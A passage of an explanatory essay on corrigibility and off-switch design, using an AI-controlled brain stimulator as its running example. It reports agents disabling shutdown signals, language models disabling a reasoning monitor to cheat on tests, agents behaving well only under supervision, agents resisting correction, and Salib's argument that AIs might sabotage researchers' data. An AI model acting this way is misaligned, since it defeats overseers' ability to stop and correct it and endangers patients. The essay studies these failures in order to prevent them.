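Another approach, called utility indifference, leaves the system's goal unchanged. When someone presses the stop button, the system receives a credit equal to the reward it expected to lose. Stuart Armstrong proposed the idea, and Soares and colleagues analysed it.

In the earlier example of a shutdown button, the rest of the day was worth 10 points without a press and nothing after one. With a credit of 10 points after a press, the expected total is

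(1 − p) × 10 + p × 10 = 10

whatever the probability p of a press. The stimulator can no longer gain by discouraging or provoking one.

The credit has to match what the system expects to earn if it keeps running. If engineers fixed it at 10 points, then on a bad day, when the device expected to earn only 6 more, it would gain 4 points from a press and again have a reason to provoke one. On a good day, when it expected to earn 13 more, it would have a reason to prevent one.

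Even a perfectly calculated credit gives the system no reason to keep its switch working. If the radio receiver for stop commands develops a fault, and repairing it would use battery power worth 0.1 points, the stimulator's expected score is 10 points without the repair and 9.9 with it, so it would leave the receiver broken. It would also accept a new signal filter that saved a little power but happened to block stop commands.

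Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result of Soares and colleagues as showing that the robot, at best, becomes indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. A designer could add a reward for passing a daily test of the stop command, but would then have to think of every other way the switch could fail. This weakness matters more for an implant that has to work for years than for a machine that engineers can inspect every morning.

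### Learning as if nobody had intervened

A system can learn to avoid overrides without planning to, as the example of the drowsy patient showed. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong tried to prevent this by changing what the system learns from an override. They treated an override as temporarily replacing the system's chosen action with another, and asked which learning methods would still learn the behaviour that would be best if the system were never overridden.

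Two standard methods give different answers. Both estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the value of what comes next. Q-learning uses the best action available at the next step, while Sarsa uses the action that actually follows:

Q-learning: reward + value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + value of the next action taken

In a simple example, the stimulator uses a setting for one hour and then chooses again. The strong setting earns 1 point in the first hour and the mild setting earns 0.8. The best choice in the second hour earns 1 point. But after an hour on the strong setting, there is a 50% chance that the patient switches the device to its fallback mode, and the second hour then earns only 0.2.

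| First setting | Value under Sarsa | Value under Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Mild | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 |

Sarsa learns to choose the mild setting because the overrides lower its estimate of the strong one's value. The overrides don't affect Q-learning's estimates, so it learns to choose the strong setting. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in their sense and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. Their guarantee covers what the system learns in the long run, provided that interruptions leave it enough chance to explore.

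Whether Q-learning learns to avoid being switched off therefore depends on how engineers record an override. If they log it as a person forcing a different setting, Q-learning can leave the override out of its estimate for the earlier action. If they log it as the device entering an off state where it earned nothing, Q-learning will treat that state as a consequence of the earlier action and learn to avoid it. Hudson identifies the same limitation in a more general form, which is that the method requires a description of the world that leaves out both the system and its shutdown signals. A small controller that sees only brain signals could meet this condition more easily than a general assistant that can read about its own off-switch.

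### No preference between a short run and a long one

Thornley's theorems show why a system with ordinary, complete preferences will usually have preferences about how long it runs. He proposes making the preferences incomplete, so that the system can prefer one history to another only if both have the same length. For example, it can prefer five facts to three when both histories are short or both are long, but it has no preference between any short history and any long one.

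This differs from valuing the two equally. If a system valued three facts in a short life exactly as much as three in a long one, it would prefer the long life once that life held a fourth fact. Under Thornley's rule, the system still has no preference after the fourth fact is added. Clark notes that his argument about the losses overrides cause doesn't cover such a system, because his calculation only works if a system can compare every outcome on a single scale.

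Cullen and colleagues (2026), working with Thornley, trained reinforcement-learning agents to follow the rule. As Thorstad describes it, an agent moves around a grid collecting coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. The training method, called DReST, reduces the reward when the agent repeats games of the same length. This is meant to make the agent vary the length at random while still collecting coins well at each length.

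The researchers used two measures. Neutrality is

−Σ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l)

where Pr(L = l) is the probability that the game lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, an agent that always chooses the longer one scores 0, one that chooses it 90 per cent of the time scores 0.47, and one that chooses each half the time scores the maximum of 1. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects in a game of a given length with the most that any agent could collect in that length, and then averages over the lengths. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. The tests show that training can produce this pattern in small artificial worlds, but not that an agent with a rich model of people would keep to it.

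A stimulator that followed the rule would not treat the patient worse today to lower its chance of being switched off tomorrow. For example, it would have no reason to make the patient drowsy just to run longer.

Hudson objects that the rule still falls short of corrigibility, because it treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Suppose a clinician sends a stop command at noon, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that it fails. When the stimulator compares histories that last until evening, it considers only those in which the command failed. It could then prepare for an afternoon of treatment that will almost certainly never happen, perhaps by changing settings in ways that affect the patient before the stop takes effect. If the stimulator properly weighted outcomes by their probability, those preparations would be nearly worthless.

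### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops a proposal that *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2025) also discusses. Developers would give an AI system the main goal of being shut down but make that goal hard to reach. If the system can't shut itself down, its next best option is to do useful work. Developers could also promise to shut it down in return for doing the work well.

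Conitzer describes two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. Any ability that would worry the developers should let the system escape the inner sandbox and reach a simple shutdown button. The outer sandbox should be as hard to escape as possible. If the developers fear unrestricted web access, for example, they can set up a website that opens the inner sandbox as soon as the system visits it. A system that gained web access would visit the site and press the button before doing anything else.

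This design has an advantage for brain devices because it doesn't depend on a person noticing the danger, so it could work even when stimulation had impaired the patient's judgement. Conitzer also points out that people may fail to stop a system because they enjoy its benefits, which could easily happen with a device that makes its owner feel better.

Conitzer sketches a proof that developers would never create a system with dangerous capabilities. The proof needs four assumptions: some lower level of capability is enough to escape the inner sandbox, developers test a system at such a level before building a stronger one, this system immediately escapes and presses the button, and the developers then stop building stronger systems. He calls these assumptions strong and uses the proof mainly to show how much could go wrong.

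A stimulator would probably fail the first assumption. Its ordinary output already reaches the brain of the patient who holds the switch, so it could influence her without escaping from a sandbox. If the switch is her handset, the device would gain by provoking her into pressing it, like the controller that lost points at every step. Hudson describes the general problem, in which a reward for accepting shutdown encourages a system to trigger shutdown requests that nobody would otherwise have made. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the same warning in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, saying that a system that wants to be shut down may act "really spooky" to make people do it.

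Conitzer adds that people might come to depend on a system for years before it worked out how to shut itself down. This would be a serious problem for a patient. He suggests using escape routes that a system finds either at once or never. For a stimulator, the goal would also have to be a return to the fallback mode, because cutting the current to zero would bring back the symptoms.

### The corrigibility transformation

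Hudson starts with nearly any goal and changes the reward so that the system pursues the same task but accepts a stop or a new goal. The method first gives the system a reliable way to refuse without penalty, so that the system no longer gains from working on other ways to prevent a stop, such as blocking the receiver.

Next, the system receives a single reward when it chooses an action, before the action takes place, and gives no weight to later rewards. The reward is a prediction of how much the original goal would gain in the long run if the system took that action and refused any stop. It receives this reward even if it accepts the stop. Finally, a small bonus, δ, makes accepting better than refusing:

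Reward for an action while refusing = Q(action, refusing)

Reward for the same action while accepting = Q(action, refusing) + δ

Here Q is the predicted long-run total under the original goal. Suppose the rest of the stimulator's day is worth 10 points, the patient will send a stop command with probability 0.1, and blocking the receiver first would subtract 0.5 points. The bonus is 1.

| What the stimulator does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
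|---|---|---|
| Treats, refusing any stop | 10 | 10 |
| Treats, accepting any stop | 9 | 11 |
| Blocks the receiver, treats, refusing any stop | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Blocks the receiver, treats, accepting any stop | 9.5 | 10.5 |

If the designers had kept the original goal and only removed the system's ability to refuse, its best remaining option would have been to block the receiver, which scores 9.5 points against 9. Under the transformed goal, its best option is to treat the patient, leave the receiver alone and accept a stop.

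Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself, and that the system performs as well as it would under the original goal until the first request to change or stop it. The performance result also assumes that the world responds to what a system does and not to which goal it has. People might break that assumption by treating an obedient system differently. The transformed goal also gives the system no reason to avoid blocking a stop if it can do so without any loss to its performance. Hudson therefore recommends designing the stop channel so that disrupting it reduces the system's performance at least slightly.

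### What Hudson's experiments found

In the first experiment, an agent had to cross two squares on a grid to reach a target. Each square had a 90 per cent chance of triggering a shutdown, but only one represented a permitted shutdown request. The agent could press buttons to disable these shutdown signals. Hudson trained each design 64 times. In the two versions of the test where the permitted signal was active, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of runs, about as often as the 90 per cent chance allowed. No other design reached 10 per cent. Agents that were unable to refuse shutdown often disabled the permitted signal, doing so in 63 per cent of runs in one version and 80 per cent in the other.

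The comparison is less convincing than these figures make it look. Before the main training, all the agents practised paths on which they refused shutdown. Hudson then offered one group 128 points for accepting a shutdown, against 32 for reaching the target, but that group still accepted only 9 per cent of the time. Those agents had not learned the behaviour that earned the most points, so their refusals don't show what their reward encouraged. The agents that could not refuse are better evidence, because they pressed the button as a result of their reward.

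In the second experiment, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a request to update to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted 95 to 98 per cent of these updates, and ordinary agents accepted about 5 per cent. Agents that could not refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.3 supervised fruit per run, compared with 7.8 for ordinary agents. A stimulator could similarly behave well during clinic visits and use its preferred settings at home.

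Hudson also tested three language models on 64 programming tasks that they could complete only by cheating, while a second model monitored their reasoning. In the first two settings, Hudson told the models that their goal was to pass the tests without getting caught. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time on average. With a prompt based on the transformation, the rate fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning almost disappeared.

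But that prompt told the models to behave as though they would disable the monitor, but not to actually disable it, so the drop could be mostly due to the models following a clear instruction. Hudson expects training on the transformed goal to have a more robust effect than a prompt, but hasn't yet tested this on language models.

The method is also difficult to apply to a person because the system has to predict what would happen if it refused a stop, and the most direct way to learn this is to refuse some. Hudson's training methods include occasional refusals. These are harmless in a simulated brain, but in a patient they would mean sometimes ignoring the off-switch. The stimulator could learn a lot from days without a stop, when accepting and refusing lead to the same result. It would still need a simulator, or a cautious estimate, to predict the hours after a refused stop.

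### When an objection should change the treatment

In the 24-hour example, overrides led an ordinary maximiser to rank a strong setting that left the patient drowsy first, the mild setting second and the other strong setting third. The table compares the totals behind this ranking with those a device would expect if it ignored every stop.

| Setting | Total when overrides count as lost reward | Total if every stop is ignored |
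|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9.2 | 24 |
| Mild | 15.4 | 19.2 |
| Strong, patient drowsy | 19.2 | 24 |

The last column shows how the corrigibility transformation scores the settings. Safely interruptible learning and Thornley's rule would rank them the same way, since the strong setting earns more reward than the mild one in every hour the device runs. All of these designs remove the reward for making the patient drowsy, but they also remove the incentive to choose the mild setting, so the patient would have to turn down the same unpleasant setting every evening.

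Designers would therefore have to include the patient's comfort in the original goal. If they subtracted 0.3 points an hour because the strong setting is unpleasant, that setting's total would fall to 16.8, and the mild setting would win. A clinician could also remove the strong setting from the device's options after repeated overrides, as Gupta and colleagues' bandit controller does after a complaint. A person or a rule would then change the treatment in response to the patient's objections, without giving the device a reason to prevent those objections.

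Before that correction, the transformation would still leave the strong setting and the drowsy version tied at 24 points each. A small error in the predicted reward could then make the system choose the drowsy version. Alertness therefore needs to be a separate part of the goal, or to be protected by a limit that the learning part can't change.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms thinks it is a mistake to add corrigibility to a system that has other goals. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose overriding objective is to empower chosen people to guide, correct and control them. The system would do useful work because those people ask it to, not because the result is one of its own goals.

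Harms's reason is that any other goal can conflict with correction. He imagines a system that is 99 per cent corrigible and 1 per cent concerned with making paperclips. Escaping human control would help it make paperclips but violate its corrigibility, and he admits that nobody knows whether it would try to escape. His overview of the strategy, *0. CAST*, therefore advises against training corrigibility as one desirable property among many.

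This design would meet some requirements the others leave out. A stimulator whose only goal was to keep people able to correct it would have a reason to repair a broken receiver, report a drifting sensor and avoid settings that make the patient drowsy or impulsive. It would lower the tremor because the patient had asked it to, and it would stop when asked because it had no separate goal of lowering the tremor.

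But the stimulator would need a good model of what it means for a person to remain in control. Carter and colleagues' controller describes brain activity with six numbers, which can't represent this goal. The designers would also have to choose whom to empower, and a device designed to empower its maker might do so at the patient's expense.

Little evidence supports the idea so far. Harms told Wiblin in an interview that almost no empirical work had followed his proposal, and he called the strategy extremely dangerous for very powerful systems. He hopes that a nearly corrigible system would help people find and fix its remaining flaws. He has since discarded his own mathematical definition of the goal, after finding that it could reward a system for causing enormous harm.

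### What acceptance costs

Thorstad argues that some of these designs make systems worse at their work, using Thornley's rule as his example. In one grid, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button so it can collect both coins. A neutral agent chooses the short game half the time. If it can reach only one coin in the short game, it averages 1.5 coins instead of 2. If the long game offered 100 coins, it would average 50.5, but its usefulness score would still be perfect because that score compares it only with agents whose games have the same length.

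He compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you would be richer if you didn't pay, whether or not you go to jail, so you shouldn't pay. It fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best for each length of game but ignores its power to choose a better length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

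Thorstad accepts that necessary safety measures can be worth some lost performance, but he objects to giving up performance before anyone has shown that the danger is real. His objection is persuasive for current brain stimulators, because no controller that engineers have built for one represents an off-switch. A clinician who keeps such a controller within fixed limits already has most of the protection offered by systems designed to accept being switched off.

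If a safeguard weakens the learned treatment of a more capable stimulator, the patient can usually go back to constant stimulation. The safeguard can therefore take away at most the benefit that learning added, as long as the fallback mode still works. Suppose learning adds 1 point of benefit a day over constant stimulation, and a safeguard reduces this to 0.8. Over a year the patient loses 73 points. If a manic episode would take away 2,000 points and the safeguard lowered its yearly chance from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, it would prevent an expected loss of 80 points and be just worth having. Nobody has measured these quantities for a learning implant, but doctors already accept a similar trade-off when they cap the current of an adaptive stimulator.

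The reply doesn't work for every design. A stimulator with no preference about how long it runs might not remind the patient to charge its battery, because the reminder would only make it run longer. The patient could then lose the constant stimulation as well as the learned treatment. Designers who used Thornley's rule would have to leave battery warnings, and anything else that keeps basic treatment going, to a separate part of the device that doesn't learn.

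## Does that acceptance survive when the system rewrites itself?

A clinician who tests the off-switch learns only about the version of the software running at the time. Suppose the stimulator stops on command at every clinic visit in its first year. It then rewrites its radio routine so that the receiver turns on for one second every ten minutes instead of staying on. This saves power and leaves the treatment unchanged, so the device's reward goes up. But if the patient's handset sends the stop command only once, the implant will now nearly always miss it, even though the reward function is the same and the device was not trying to avoid a stop.

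Small risks of this kind build up. If each rewrite had a 1 per cent chance of breaking the stop command and nobody repeated the test, the command would have only a 37 per cent chance of still working after 100 rewrites.

Copies raise the same problem, because a program on the phone may load a new policy into an implant that the patient stopped the day before. Corrigibility therefore also has to cover whatever the system builds or turns into. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say in *Understanding Trust* that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is never motivated to change it, so it repeats from version to version like the pattern on a tiled floor.

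### Which agents keep their goal?

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Tom Everitt and colleagues asked when an agent that can edit its own goal will do so. The answer depends on which goal the agent uses to judge the future and on whether it predicts how an edit would change its later behaviour.

Suppose the stimulator's goal awards up to 1 point a day, and good treatment earns 0.8. The device could replace this goal with one that awards 1 point whatever happens. It would then have no reason to treat the patient, and each day would earn only 0.2 points under the old goal. The table shows how three kinds of agent would value the next ten days.

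| Agent | How it judges the edit | Keeps the goal | Replaces the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will hold afterwards | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that its behaviour won't change | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, predicting its new behaviour | 8 | 2 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. The ignorant agent rates keeping and replacing its goal equally, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts with the best policy for that goal, every policy it later adopts will serve the goal equally well.

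The proof assumes that the agent can predict exactly what each edit would do, which no learned controller can. It also covers only edits to the agent itself. A realistic stimulator whose goal is a low beta reading could keep that goal unchanged and still interfere with the recording.

The same reasoning can lead the agent to resist its overseers. Suppose a clinician finds that the stimulator disturbs the patient's sleep and wants to add a penalty for strong evening pulses. Weaker evening pulses would leave beta power higher, so the next ten days might be worth 6 points by the old goal instead of 8. The realistic agent would count the correction as a loss of 2 points, just as it counted its own harmful edit as a loss of 6. Everitt and colleagues say that such an agent will resist its designers' changes. This claim is an inference one step beyond their theorems, because their model leaves out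 edits made by other people.

They add that a realistic agent whose goal is meant to change as it learns what people value will have an incentive to remove that learning. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected score. The off-switch game avoids the first problem by fixing the goal as "whatever the patient values" and letting only the robot's beliefs about those values change. In general, preserving the goal helps an overseer only if the goal includes accepting correction, which designs such as Hudson's corrigibility transformation try to achieve.

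### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A more cautious system could refuse to rewrite itself until it had proved the new version safe. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, follows a similar rule and makes only changes it has proved will raise its expected utility. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) shows that Löb's theorem, a result in logic, obstructs the most straightforward version of this idea.

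Suppose the stimulator takes an action only after proving that it is safe, using a fixed set of axioms and rules called T. The new version would also use T. The old version can't check the new version's actions one by one, because the rewrite is meant to find treatments that the old version could not. The old version therefore needs a general guarantee that any action the new version proves safe really is safe.

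Let S be the statement "4 milliamps in the evening is safe". The guarantee for S is then "if T proves S, then S is true". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this guarantee only if it can also prove S. His proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which is "if T proves L, then S is true".

1. If T proved L, it could check that proof and so also prove that it had proved L. Together with L, this gives S. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
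2. Now suppose T also proves the guarantee, "if T proves S, then S is true". Joining the two gives "if T proves L, then S is true".
3. That sentence is L, so T has proved L.
4. T can therefore prove that it has proved L, and from this and L it proves S.

None of these steps depends on whether 4 milliamps is safe. If T could prove the guarantee for every statement, it would prove every statement, including that the same current is harmful. A consistent system therefore can't guarantee all the proofs of a successor that reasons the same way. It could guarantee those of a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one, so the system would lose reasoning power with every rewrite.

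Logicians have proposed several ways around this. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests limiting the second agent to proving theorems, or restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. It also points to ways of building an endless chain of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself in this way, and offers two replacements.

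Another response is to give up certainty. Demski and colleagues build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In their simplest result, an agent chooses its whole policy in advance, and only its outward behaviour affects how well it does. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The assumption about behaviour would fail for a stimulator, because more efficient code saves battery even when the pulses are the same, which was the reason for the radio rewrite. Demski and colleagues present their results as sketches, and they concede that a second theorem, for an agent that decides one step at a time, assumes without justification that the agent's own decisions are good.

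Löb's theorem is a smaller problem for implants than it may seem. It limits what a system can prove about all the reasoning of a successor like itself, but it doesn't stop an engineer from proving that one fixed piece of code never lets the current exceed 4 milliamps, as long as the device can't rewrite that code.

*Understanding Trust* also applies its definition to people. An AI system trusts someone if it would not modify them given the opportunity. A brain stimulator that trusted its patient in this sense would leave the patient's judgement alone even when changing it would raise the score.

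### Five values in strict order

Nayebi proposes to specify what every version must inherit. He proves that no single reward can satisfy all five of his conditions for corrigibility in every environment where the agent can shut down, tamper with its reward or reach catastrophes that score well. He therefore gives the system five separate values, with weights so far apart that a lower value can't outweigh a higher one. The weights in the table are invented but satisfy his rules for a single round, provided that any irreversible act loses at least half a point for impact.

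| Value | How the stimulator gains or loses points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing a change and waiting for approval, −1 for acting alone or shutting itself off | 10 |
| Switch access | Loses up to 1 for changing the chance that the off-switch works | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | Loses up to 1 for changing what it could still achieve later | 5 |
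| Task | Between −1 and +1 for the treatment | 1 |

If the stimulator changes the evening setting without asking, its deference score falls from +1 to −1, which lowers its total by 20 points after weighting. It could gain back at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points from truthfulness, low impact and treatment, so asking always scores higher, however good the new setting is.

Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy for such a system is to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth, avoid irreversible steps and only then pursue its task. This holds even if the person judges badly. His proof that the person also benefits assumes what he calls vigilance, meaning that the person refuses whenever the evidence suggests that refusing is better. A patient made euphoric by stimulation wouldn't meet this condition.

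A second theorem covers many rounds and systems that start other agents. It limits the probability that the system ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step:

P(failure) ≤ ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

Here ε combines the errors in what the system has learned and in its planning, C depends on the gaps between the weights, and T is the number of rounds. The discount factor γ is how much a point in the next round is worth compared with a point now.

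According to the paper's abstract, the system may learn each value with some mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible history. Engineers can estimate an average error from recorded brain signals, but they can't test every state a brain might enter. An error could do the most harm in an unusual state, such as the start of a manic episode.

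The discount factor, γ, is a greater difficulty. The proof requires each safety margin to outweigh everything the system could gain in later rounds. The margin for low impact is smaller than that value's own weight, w. The theorem's allowance for later rounds is more than 8w × γ/(1 − γ), because the three higher values weigh more than w each. The margin can therefore exceed the allowance only if γ is below 1/9. With one round a day, the stimulator would have to weight tomorrow's outcomes at less than a ninth of today's, which makes little sense for treating a chronic disease. With γ that low, each extra round also makes the bound more than nine times larger. After ten days the sum in brackets exceeds 435 million, so the bound would be useful only if the errors were extremely small.

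Nayebi also models a gradual loss of control, with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. Even if no safety failure occurs, he shows only that the chance of the meter getting close to 1 is at most about 61 per cent for a single round and 99.5 per cent over 100 rounds, which is too weak a limit to reassure a patient.

The theorem also assumes, rather than proves, that every new agent inherits the five values unchanged. An attacker or a faulty rewrite could replace them. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever break the rules. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that misbehaves only if that program eventually stops running. A perfect safety checker could then tell which programs stop, but Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for all programs. Nayebi says that checking a limited number of steps is feasible.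 The maker of a stimulator could check an update that way, but would have to repeat the check after each rewrite.

### What self-modifying software has done

Working systems rely on tests instead of proofs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with one simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, their program picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The program then tested the resulting agent on programming tasks.

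The share of tasks the agents solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on the SWE-bench benchmark and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot. The agents gained better editing tools and ways to review their own work. Zhang and colleagues ran them in a sandbox under human oversight. Much of the system stayed fixed, as the agents did not retrain the language models and could not alter the archive or the rules for choosing parents.

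A new agent entered the archive if it ran and could still edit code. Agents were selected for coding ability, so any other property would last only as long as no rewrite happened to disturb it. A stimulator that kept whichever version scored best on beta power and battery use would have kept the version that put its receiver to sleep. Its makers would need to also test whether each version responds to the stop command.

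A good score may also be weak evidence about later versions. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's benchmark performance doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement. There is also no convenient time to test some newer agents. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

The clearest evidence that safety can wear away comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They had a coding agent built on the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B work through programming problems for three rounds, summarising useful strategies as it went. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code beforehand, but only 54.4 per cent with the summaries in its memory. The rate at which harmful requests succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The model's weights did not change,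 so these shifts came from notes about how to solve ordinary programming problems.

Changing the weights had similar effects. Every model Shao and colleagues tested was less safe after training on tasks it had generated itself. The safety of two models, measured every ten steps, declined gradually over 200 training steps. One agent that operated a computer avoided phishing sites before its self-training but clicked on them afterwards.

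In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they received. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. A medical agent whose record favoured reassurance told someone with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. The researchers wrote these records by hand, so the percentage doesn't predict how often this would happen in use. However, they saw similar results in simulated conversations.

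The experiments measured refusals and harmful actions in models from 2025, so they don't show whether an agent still accepts being stopped. But accepting a stop, like refusing a harmful request, is a behaviour that developers train into a system and that later learning may not reward. Unless the learning process tests for it, there is little reason to expect it to last better than refusals did.

### Would a system avoid improving itself?

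In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that the danger may be smaller than it looks. Salib reasons that a more capable successor with different aims would threaten its predecessor's aims, much as a more capable AI system might threaten people's. A system that recognised this would have a reason not to build such a successor.

A system couldn't remove the risk that its successor will have a different aim by copying its reward function, because training often produces an aim that only resembles the reward. In Salib's example, a system rewarded for making paper clips comes to aim at bending metal. It trains a stronger successor on the same rewards, but the successor finds that casting clips is faster and comes to aim at casting. The successor is a failure by the first system's standard. The first system can't copy its real aim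 either, because that aim is spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

Whether a system would hold back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and giving a successor the right aims. Salib expects systems to recognise the risk first and learn to pass on the right aims last, because most people can follow the argument about risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. On this view, systems of roughly human ability would hold off improving themselves until they had solved alignment.

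The argument applies only to systems that model their own goals, as Salib acknowledges. A stimulator that learned by trial and error would change its policy thousands of times without comparing its current goals with its future ones. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote themselves because the program around them assigned that task, so a reluctance to improve would have mattered only if it outweighed the instruction. People may also keep building stronger systems whatever the existing ones do. Salib replies that AI systems might cooperate to prevent this, perhaps by showing each other their code.

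That reply creates a new problem for overseers. Salib suggests that such systems might corrupt researchers' data or add bugs to their programs, and that this could be beneficial if it stops people from creating something worse. But a stimulator with the same motive would have a reason to block its maker's repairs. Like the realistic agent that protects its goal, it would remain stable in a way that harms the patient.

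### The update channel

An implant has too little energy to make large changes to itself. The transformer in the Davis speech decoder took at least 24 hours to train on one graphics card. If the card drew 300 watts, training used at least 7.2 kilowatt-hours, or 1,440 times the capacity of the 5 watt-hour battery that Nguyen and colleagues assume. A stimulator's policy could be far smaller, and tuning a current takes almost no energy. But a new network or a major rewrite would most likely come from a phone or the maker's servers as an update.

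The update channel is therefore the best place to stop self-improvement. A program on a server could rewite itself every hour, and the patient's treatment would stay the same until the implant accepted a new version. A small gatekeeping program on the implant could accept only versions that an authorised person had signed, and keep the previous version and the fallback mode ready. The learning part must be unable to rewrite the gatekeeper. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests this kind of restriction for self-modifying machines. Deciding who should be authorised to sign is partly up to regulators.

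Before signing the new version, engineers could load it into an identical device on a bench and send it 300 stop commands at random times. If it obeyed all of them, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would miss fewer than one in 100 under those conditions. The version with the sleeping receiver would miss one of the first few commands. The test would be less useful against a version that behaved differently when supervised, like the agents in Hudson's experiment that learned to avoid supervised fruit.

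The gate also has to cover stored data, not just code and network weights. The coding agent that lost its refusals had changed only by accumulating notes. If a stimulator's policy reads a stored record of past results, that record can change the treatment without any update passing through the channel. Designers would have to limit what the device can store, or let a clinician clear the record.

Closing the channel would be a mistake, because the patient may need a repair to a faulty radio routine or a defence against a newly discovered attack. The implant should be able to block learned changes and still accept repairs. Repairs need the same checks, since an attacker would probably describe malicious code as a repair.

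Freitas (2003), in *Nanomedicine, Volume IIA*, proposed a similar separation for medical nanorobots, hypothetical machines small enough to work among the body's cells. His rule is that they should never replicate inside a person. Factories would make them in a controlled environment, and doctors would inject or implant them. Freitas argued that treating a patient and manufacturing machines are different jobs, and that a device built only for treatment would be simpler, smaller and more efficient. He thought the FDA was unlikely ever to approve for general use a nonbiological nanodevice capable of "replication, evolution, or mutation" in the body.

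He also saw no need for much intelligence on board. An artificial red blood cell might need about 1,000 operations a second and a cell-repair machine up to a billion, while a conservative estimate for a computer equivalent to a human brain is at least 10 trillion. These are estimates for machines that nobody has built. But a stimulator could follow the same principle, with the learning done outside the body and only the finished controller placed inside, as with the neuromorphic chip by Nguyen and colleagues.

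A strict version of the rule would make the patient wait for the next update as the disease progressed, while a device that tuned its current within the clinician's limits could respond the same day. Allowing tuning inside the body, but requiring new policies and code to pass through the gate, would keep most of that benefit.

One faulty update could reach every patient, so the maker should send each version to a few patients first and wait long enough for slow harms to appear, such as lost sleep or growing debts.

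## How would an off-switch work when switching off can harm the patient?

A stop command that cut the current to zero would be easy to design and test, but it would be dangerous for some patients, because people can come to depend on an implant. Designers of a safe off-switch therefore have to decide what the device does after someone presses it.

### When stopping does harm

When deep brain stimulation stops, the symptoms of Parkinson's disease usually return. A few patients develop withdrawal syndrome, which is much worse. Within hours or days they become rigid and almost unable to move, run a fever and lose control of basic functions such as blood pressure. They may be unable to swallow their tablets. Higher doses often don't help, but restarting the stimulation usually does.

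The risk of serious harm from losing stimulation seems low but real. *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients* (Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues, 2026) covered 210 people with brain stimulators, 28 of whom had a battery run out. Most of the 28 got worse only for a while, but three needed intensive care. That is 1.4 per cent of all the patients but 11 per cent of those who lost stimulation, which is the more relevant figure for an off-switch. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from 2 to 28 per cent. The study also left out patients whose doctors had switched the device off on purpose, so it can't measure the risk of a short, planned pause.

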